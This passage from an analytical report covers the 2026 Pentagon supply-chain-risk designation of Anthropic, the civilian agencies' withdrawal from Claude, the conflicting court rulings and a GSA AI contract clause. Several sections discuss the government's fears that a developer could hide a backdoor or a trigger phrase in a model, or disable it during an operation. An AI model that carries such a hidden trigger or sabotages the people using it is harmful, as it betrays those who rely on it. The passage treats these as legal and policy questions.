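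The behaviour of the people with money at stake also suggests that the refusal was not a publicity campaign. Anthropic's investors pressed for de-escalation, The Decoder reports, and Amodei was still trying to reach a deal with Michael in March, whereas a publicity campaign would have required keeping the quarrel going. Anthropic may have misjudged how far the Pentagon would go and then made the best of the publicity. Its leaders may also have both meant what they said and expected to benefit from it in the long run.

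## The supply chain risk designation and the response of US agencies

In the week beginning 27 February 2026, the government took four measures against Anthropic, each with a different scope. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. During the same months, other officials, some at a Pentagon intelligence agency, were working with Anthropic on a newer model.

### From the president's post to the removal order

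At 3:47 p.m. on Friday 27 February, just over an hour before Hegseth's 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

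A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power" over military operations, and he directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. But he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

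The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops, whether directly or through another contractor. The Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation on 5 March, "effective immediately", and Fortune (2026) called the move unprecedented. The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into every defence contract. RTÉ reported that contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

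Suppose a company made boots for the army and used Claude to answer emails from civilian shoppers. Hegseth's post required it to give up either Claude or its army business. The formal designation let it keep both, as long as it didn't use Claude in its work for the army. A cautious lawyer would still have worried about the post, because Hegseth never withdrew it. The government did later concede that no statute authorized him to issue so broad a ban.

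Some contractors acted within days. An investor at J2 Ventures, which backs defence startups, said ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them. Anthropic, a party to the litigation, estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but Judge Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March, so the growth is weak evidence of the effect they would have had if they had stayed in force.

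### Michael's memorandum

The government's whole written case for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it Monday 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth announced the decision. The Pentagon had not recorded any supply chain concern about Anthropic before that day.

| Michael's claim | What the court record shows |
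|---|---|
| AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation | Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has installed |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | An installed model does not change. Anthropic would have to train a complete replacement, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it |
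| Claude is a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The government never described how a backdoor would work. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before use, without Anthropic's supervision |
| Anthropic demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions | Michael later traced this to the disputed remark of 4 December about calling the company for an exception. Lin found no other evidence for it |
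| Anthropic used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" | Amodei did argue his case in an essay, an interview and a public statement. The private talks stayed courteous, and officials spoke to the press too |
| Anthropic's leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation | One executive put a question to a software supplier. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection |

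Most of the technical evidence against Michael's claims came from two Anthropic executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government, which could examine the models on its own systems, offered nothing to contradict the executives. It was also auditing Anthropic's existing software for tampering and did not tell the court that it had found any.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. By the summer the government was telling the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly train a flaw into a future version of the model.

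That fear is harder to dismiss, because testers could put ten thousand prompts to a model and never type the one phrase that its developer had trained it to mishandle. But any developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Its only remaining reason to single out Claude was distrust of Anthropic. A general might reasonably worry more about a supplier with moral objections to some military uses than about one with none. But a saboteur would have done better to sign the contract and hide its objections, and Anthropic had stated its objections openly and offered to help the Pentagon replace it.

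Michael's original fear, that a supplier might interfere during an operation, applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, since OpenAI says its safety software can block some of what its models do. Technical access therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and hired OpenAI.

Michael based much of his argument on Anthropic's behavior. He wrote that what began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" became an unacceptable threat during the talks because of the company's terms, its supposed approval role and its statements to the press. Speaking to a newspaper does not make a company's software less secure, though it may reveal the speaker's attitude to an official. If the Pentagon found Anthropic too difficult to work with, it could have declined to renew the contract without finding that the company was a danger to the country.

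### How the civilian agencies acted

Trump's order affected agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had announced in August 2025 that it would offer Claude to all three branches. On 27 February it told agencies that it was immediately suspending every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform. It also said it stood with the president against "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

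State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company wherever it was a subcontractor. The explanation was "[p]er POTUS", meaning on the president's orders. The next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model and wrote that its use was "strictly prohibited". On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products at the president's direction, and by the end of the week its staff had lost access to them.

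The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable its version of Claude. On 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had not already worked out what it would lose. An Anthropic business partner with a contract at the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, switched to a rival model for that work.

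None of these messages, as Lin quotes them, mentions a fault in Claude or a risk that the agency itself had found. In court the agencies described their decisions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional tools, but it is unlikely that so many would independently have made the same choice over one weekend. Lin found that eight civilian agencies had issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products because of Trump's post. Five others, including Health and Human Services, had taken steps that she could not call final. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of any action by a few more bodies, such as the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. They may have had little or no Anthropic software to remove, so this does not necessarily mean that they resisted.

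Agencies normally follow the president's orders, so we can infer little about what their own experts thought of Claude from how quickly they complied, but we can infer something about Anthropic's influence. The company had been selling to the government for more than a year, and its products had passed demanding security reviews. If it had built a group of officials willing to protect it, they would have had reason to ask for exemptions or delays that week. Lin's account contains no sign that anyone did.

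### Continued talks and the Mythos model

Michael's conduct was at odds with his memorandum. On 4 March, two days after he called Anthropic a hostile party, he sent Amodei the email saying the two sides were "very close", and added that he was "running out of time".

The government told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that was the danger, no contract wording could have removed it, and Michael should not have been close to signing anything. His continued negotiating would have made sense if the danger lay in Anthropic's contract terms, because better terms would have removed it. The six-month transition is easier to defend, because removing Claude overnight during the war with Iran might have been more dangerous than keeping it for a while.

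The cooperation over Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April, is even harder to reconcile with the designation. Before giving any outsider access, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on what Mythos could do. It later gave government partners access, and it paid for work on securing critical software at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's products weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, whose head had just designated the company a risk to national security systems.

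Some of this cooperation may be less contradictory than it looks. An engineer who uses Mythos to search a program for security flaws can check each one before acting on it, so an untrustworthy model would do less harm there than in a system that helps choose targets. The government could have made that argument, but it gave Lin no evidence to explain the cooperation.

The cooperation was not always friendly, and by June the government was restricting two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After meeting Amodei at the G7 summit, Trump said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*). A week later the Commerce Department, which had blocked Mythos, allowed companies and agencies to use it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had "determined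 that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

In early September Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and said the company was "back on the right side", but the next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, both at the Pentagon and for the companies that supply it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) adds that Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House, after personality differences involving Amodei had worsened the dispute.

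### The Pentagon stops using Claude

In August Lin struck down the designation of 3 March, but the Pentagon had made a second one under a different law. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin had never required the Pentagon to use Claude, so it could remove Claude regardless of the rulings.

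The Pentagon had meant to stop using Anthropic's products by the end of August but was late because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's coverage. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, Vincent reports. Maven, the Palantir system that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence, had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

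Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said soon afterwards that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had not affected operations (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster. Both men had reason to describe the change as smooth, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael had ordered the move. An unnamed official told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified platform, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the remark is poor evidence about which model is better.

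If Sankar is right, the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic was real but temporary. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon could have corrected that mistake without designating any supplier a supply chain risk.

### What the blacklisting shows about capture

Under the third of the four tests, capture would mean agencies doing what Anthropic wanted at the public's expense. The Pentagon refused the company's terms, tried to cut it off from its other customers and replaced it with its competitors. Civilian agencies dropped it within days. This is strong evidence that Anthropic had not captured the Pentagon or the White House, which gave the order. It also counts against any theory that the company's warnings about AI had frightened federal officials into obeying it.

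The designation is much weaker evidence about what Anthropic was trying to do. David Sacks had accused the company of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, and it could have pursued one and failed. The government would have punished a company that hoped to control military policy in much the same way as one that only feared its model would hit the wrong target. Hegseth and Trump said Anthropic wanted control, but they could have said so without evidence.

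The blacklisting also leaves open whether Anthropic had influence elsewhere. Sacks's complaint was mainly about state legislatures, over which the Pentagon has no control. Within the federal government, the company went from outcast in February to trusted partner of Commerce Secretary Lutnick in September. Lutnick explained the change by saying "They've done what we asked", which suggests that officials were influencing the company at least as much as it was influencing them. But Anthropic was also briefing officials on dangers that it understood better than they did, while offering a product to deal with them. Its free help may have been public-spirited and may also lead to paid contracts. Officials who learn about a threat mainly from a company that sells the defence can come to share its view of what the rules should be, even if nobody intends it.

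There is no public evidence that these briefings produced a rule that favoured Anthropic. The clearest use of government power over Mythos was the Commerce Department's block, which held back Anthropic's own product. The block could still help Anthropic later if the department began to require the same clearance from every developer. Anthropic would already know what officials wanted, while a startup with one model and a few months' funding would have to find out.

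## The two court rulings on the designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on the same day, and two federal courts reached opposite results on the designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic. The statutes' wording explains part of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth had acted and how far to trust his judgment.

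### Two statutes and two courts

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2011 and lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. A company that wants to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law must petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, as Lawfare explains. Challenges under the 2011 law begin in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In the California case, it also challenged President Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with the company.

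On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. Her injunction did not cover the designation under the 2018 law, and on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's supply of AI in wartime. Anthropic therefore remained under the 2018 law's designation through the spring and summer, while the other designation was suspended.

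Both laws define a "supply chain risk", in similar but not identical words.

| | 2011 law (§ 3252) | 2018 law (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | The list also includes sabotage and malicious functions, but has "manipulate" where the 2011 law has "subvert" |
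| What they might do it to | The design, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system, among other things | The design or operation of a product the government buys (a "covered article"), among other things |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "deny" the product's function, among other effects |

The 2011 law covers sabotage by enemies. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 law covers sabotage by anybody, including a loyal American company or one of its employees.

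The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" may matter just as much. Subverting a system means working against it, usually in secret, while manipulating it can mean little more than handling or adjusting it. An engineer who retrains a model to refuse certain requests, and tells the customer, has arguably manipulated the model without subverting anything.

### Lin's reading of the 2011 law

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic without a trial because Lin found no real dispute about the important facts. She held that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and hacks, and that an open disagreement over contract terms was neither. Emil Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the definition. In court, the government argued instead that a company so hostile in the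 press might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing to support that claim. She wrote that, under the government's reading, a supplier could become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or being stubborn about a contract.

Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress required. He had to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered and why they were inadequate. He wrote the required sentence, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, and his six identical letters to the committees discussed none. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

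The obvious alternative to the designation was to stop buying Claude. The government replied that Claude could still reach the Pentagon through subcontractors. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never mentioned this problem, and that ordinary rules already stop contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has debarred. Her answer is incomplete, since those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include ordinary Claude. But the Pentagon could rely on the subcontractor problem only if it had considered that problem first.

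Lin also found the designation arbitrary, which in administrative law means that the agency did not give a reasoned explanation. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Pentagon's technical arguments had shifted during the lawsuit, and the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei that a deal was close. The government cited a case in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to favor an outcome before formally deciding. Lin answered that the official in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider, while Michael finished his assessment one working day after Hegseth announced the result.

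### Retaliation for speech

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for what it said. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway.

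The government did not dispute that its measures would deter people. It argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, and that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms without commenting publicly. Lin held that limits on the government's use of powerful AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. She found direct evidence of motive in Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons its risk had grown. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for about two years and called them a supply chain risk only after the dispute became public.

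Lin's reasoning is more convincing for some of the measures than for others. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that he would designate Anthropic if it refused "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and he did. This suggests that the refusal alone might have been enough to cause the designation, although by then Amodei had already argued his case in an essay and an interview. Lin also reasoned that signing would not have prevented the designation, because the government now said it feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed. This is hard to accept, since Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid the designation by signing. The government's later position is better evidence that its reasons had changed than that Hegseth would have designated Anthropic even if it had signed.

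The finding of retaliation is much stronger for Trump's order and for the ban on contractors. Removing Claude from the Treasury does not protect a missile battery, and a disagreement over military contract terms does not explain why a company that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude to answer customers' emails. Measures that go so far beyond the stated danger suggest another purpose, and both men attacked the company's politics when they announced them.

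Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer, and weigh its practical needs against the other side's right to speak. Lin thought this balancing test did not apply, because a customer who tells other companies not to deal with a supplier is doing more than choosing what to buy. She thought Anthropic would win under the test anyway. Parloff's live blog, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), covers the hearing on 30 July, where the government argued that its distrust of Anthropic justified the measures. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

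### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process was another ground. A company has no right to a government contract, but it has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as others. Before the government both takes that right away and brands the company a security risk, it must normally notify the company and let it respond. Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier, in which the judges held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

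The government may act before giving notice in an emergency, for example when a terrorist group could move its money before officials freeze it. Lin found no comparable urgency in this case. Advance notice would also have been useful, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, and the company could have explained in a letter why this was impossible. The government had no secrets to protect either, since it had filed its entire record on the public docket.

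### What Lin ordered and the case against her ruling

Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation and the contractor ban set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the agencies. She left the details to a separate order. She declined to leave the designation in force and send it back to the Pentagon for a better explanation, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. Anthropic lost its argument that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to issue his order.

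Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon could still stop using Claude, end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and hire OpenAI or anyone else. Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier. Her ruling therefore did not impose Anthropic's two limits on the military, since a defense secretary who thought them dangerous could buy another model.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, thought she had still asked too much of the Pentagon. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Michael made a similar complaint, that commanders cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an attack.

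Thayer accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. These concessions make Thayer's criticism more reasonable than Hegseth's post, but also narrower. Uncertainty about a supplier is a good reason to use a different one, which Lin allowed. That uncertainty justifies a formal finding of supply chain risk only if ordinary purchasing powers would leave Claude somewhere in the system, which is why the argument about subcontractors is so important.

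Conservatives were divided. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) sided with Lin in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* and criticised officials who make flimsy accusations against businesses and attack them on social media.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeals court's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. At the oral argument in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In April the panel had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them, as the law firm Jones Walker notes. Lin had concentrated on what the company could do to a model already in service,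 while the majority was more concerned with the next model.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on an AI news site, quotes the opinion at length. Katsas held that neither "any person" nor "manipulate" requires a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

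This reply is partly convincing. Suppose the Pentagon installs a version of Claude that helps plan missile defences, and a year later needs a better one. Anthropic trains the new version to be more cautious about weapons, and it refuses some requests that the old one accepted. Testers may catch most of the refusals, but commanders will find the rest when they need an answer quickly, and Anthropic's good intentions won't help them then.

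Katsas also accepted Michael's concern about the executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked this to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. The incident made Michael worry that the company might make its software stop working. A question to a software supplier is weak evidence that it would, but the court was deciding whether Hegseth could reasonably see a risk, which is easier to show than an intention to interfere.

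On alternatives, the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of studying every possible use of Claude by every main contractor, which would probably have been slow. The trade associations supporting Anthropic had themselves described a "compliance crisis" among companies whose products Claude had helped to make.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The judges had already called that refusal the "impetus" for the designation in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces in part. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding. Michael's memorandum is harder to reconcile with it, because he wrote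 that Anthropic's conduct in the press had increased the risk, and a court that defers to his judgment about the danger should presumably also believe him about what led to it.

The 2018 law normally requires advance notice, which Hegseth skipped on grounds of urgency. Katsas held that any mistake in doing so was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. Since Anthropic had made its case and lost, an earlier hearing would not have helped.

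This is the least persuasive part of the decision. Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" on 27 February, and an official who has said that is harder to persuade than one who is still undecided. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with his requirement that Anthropic keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a point Anthropic made in its emergency motion in March. The government could answer that an orderly withdrawal takes time even when the decision is urgent, but sending a company a letter and reading its reply takes little time.

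The general argument for deferring to Hegseth is stronger. Judges cannot test a model for hidden flaws, and they don't have to fight a war with it. A supplier loses money if the Pentagon wrongly excludes it, but soldiers may die if a court makes the Pentagon accept an untrustworthy one. Congress made the secretary responsible for balancing these risks. These are good reasons for courts to hesitate to overrule a decision not to use Claude, but weaker reasons to let an official call a supplier a security risk, because the Pentagon can usually reject a product without doing so.

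### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Anthropic fell outside the 2018 law. She read "manipulate" together with the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law was not meant to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

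Judges often interpret lists this way. For example, a law might target anyone who may "poison, contaminate or otherwise alter" a town's water. Most people would say that it does not cover a water company that openly adds chlorine. Chlorine does alter the water, but "poison" and "contaminate" show what sort of altering the legislators had in mind.

Three cases show where the judges differ:

- A hostile engineer secretly trains Claude to give wrong coordinates for friendly troops. Both laws cover this on anyone's reading.
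- Anthropic trains a new version of Claude to refuse to control unsupervised weapons, and tells the Pentagon. The 2011 law does not cover this on Lin's reading. The 2018 law covers it on Katsas's reading but not on Henderson's.
- Anthropic leaves the model alone and only writes the ban into its contract. This is closest to what it actually did. Katsas could uphold the designation because a company that insists on such a ban might also build it into a later version, while Henderson saw an honest disagreement over terms.

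The majority can fairly say that Congress must have meant something by changing the words in 2018. But Henderson's reading also gives the change a purpose. Even if the 2018 law covered only deceptive acts, it would still cover more people than the 2011 law, because a corrupt employee of a loyal American company is "any person" but not obviously "an adversary".

The majority's reading is also too broad. Every AI developer shapes its models' behaviour in training, so every developer "manipulates" them in Katsas's sense. OpenAI is a clearer case than Anthropic because it uses blocking filters. If the definition fits every supplier, the secretary has to decide which ones are dangerous, and the majority defers to him. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

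Some limits remain, because the secretary must make written findings that a court can review. But a supplier deciding whether to resist a contract clause will consider what the Pentagon could do to its business, as well as whether it might win in court years later. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's statements give a different picture of the threats it wanted to address.

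### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts can both be right about the meaning of the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2011 law. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because both courts considered the same memorandum and the same week of events. Lin found that speech was a substantial motive and that Anthropic should have had a hearing first. The D.C. Circuit found that speech was not the cause and that a hearing afterwards was enough.

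Some of this difference arises because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed the president's order and a boycott that reached far beyond the military, both of which looked like punishment. The appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looked more like a customer's decision.

The Supreme Court has not settled how much courts should defer when officials cite national security to justify a penalty and the evidence suggests that they had another reason. Just Security contrasts the census case, in which the justices refused to accept a pretext, with *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which they deferred to the president on national security and upheld a ban on travellers from several countries.

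Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Even if Claude is far too unreliable to choose targets without supervision, the Pentagon could lawfully prefer a supplier that lets generals decide whether to use AI that way. Anthropic would also have a right to defend its limits in public even if they were a mistake.

Neither court examined whether Anthropic had commercial motives; the motives at issue were those of Hegseth and Trump. The First Amendment protects a company's warnings about AI even if the company profits from them, much as it protects a newspaper that prints an editorial to attract readers. Under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, a supplier's motives are irrelevant. He wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but this concession didn't affect the result, and no one had put the company's business plans in evidence. Neither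 Lin's ruling nor the D.C. Circuit's is therefore evidence for or against the charge of regulatory capture.

### Rehearing and appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request in filings (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

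Full-court rehearings are rare, but on 20 November, while the petition was still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant this one. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Granting a rehearing would normally cancel the panel's judgment but not the designation, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic in the meantime unless the court also suspended the exclusion.

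The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. There is no public report of a separate appeal against Lin's August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit reviews her rulings and agrees with her about retaliation or notice, two appeals courts will have issued conflicting rulings about what happened the week of the designation, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to take the case.

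## The General Services Administration's contract clause for AI

While Anthropic was challenging its designation in court, the General Services Administration (GSA) was drafting AI terms for the contracts through which civilian agencies buy much of their software. On 6 March 2026, a day after the Pentagon publicly confirmed the designation, GSA proposed a clause that would let agencies use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's own policies. GSA dropped that provision in June after suppliers objected. The clause that took effect on 19 October is mostly about protecting government data.

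### Why one clause reaches many suppliers

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. The most important for this clause is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of companies with which GSA has agreed terms in advance. For example, an office at the Department of Veterans Affairs that wants software to summarise medical records can order it from a company on the Schedule without negotiating a new contract.

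GSA can change every Schedule contract at once through a "mass modification", as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. It planned to add the AI clause this way and give companies 60 days to accept. Companies can ask for an exception, but according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA's officers often refuse, and GSA may decline to extend the contract of a company that has not accepted. GSA once threatened to stop new orders to companies that refused to accept a vaccine mandate. A company that disliked the AI clause could look for an agency willing to write a separate contract, but it would probably have to leave the Schedule.

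Hegseth had already ordered "any lawful use" terms for the Pentagon's contracts in January. Civilian agencies rarely carry out attacks, so GSA's version mattered more for Anthropic's surveillance limit than for its weapons limit. For example, if a law enforcement agency's lawyers thought a model could legally analyse purchased location records, the supplier could not have objected.

### The draft of 6 March

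GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the licence irrevocable for the length of the contract. GSA added that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", though it would not require anyone to retrain a model. Baker Botts, another law firm, thought this was aimed at the layers around a model, such as filters and standing instructions. A model trained to decline a request could presumably keep declining it, but its developer could not add a filter to block the same request.

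The clause also overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement, including those of companies that supplied AI to the contractor but had no contract with the government. This would have cancelled Anthropic's two limits. The clause gave suppliers less room to use their own filters than the Pentagon had just given OpenAI. An agency and a contractor could agree to revise the licence for a particular order. A cautious developer could therefore have asked the Treasury, for example, to accept a limit on surveillance, but the developer would have needed the consent of each agency separately.

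GSA's draft still required suppliers to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including a summary of the steps between a question and its answer. If a model flagged a benefit claim as fraudulent, for example, an official could see which records it had consulted and overrule the model. GSA wanted only officials, not suppliers, to have this control. Baker Botts noted that this could conflict with the draft's demand for truthful answers, because developers make models refuse some questions that they would answer unreliably. Anthropic had defended its weapons limit on similar grounds.

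Two other requirements would have been expensive. Contractors could use only "American AI Systems", with no components that foreign entities had made, developed or controlled. Baker Botts describes a typical system that would be hard to classify, in which an American company develops the model, workers in Kenya label the training data, a factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and the servers are in Virginia. The government would also own all "Custom Developments", meaning anything a supplier designed or adapted specifically for it under the contract. Suppliers would keep their underlying systems and base models but could not reuse the custom work for anyone else without written permission.

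GSA dated the draft clause February 2026, and part of it carried out a July 2025 presidential order against "woke AI", so GSA probably started work on it before Hegseth announced the designation. The draft therefore looks more like a general policy than a punishment for one company, although Venable and Baker Botts both connected it with the Anthropic dispute, which is natural given the timing.

### A small company caught between two contracts

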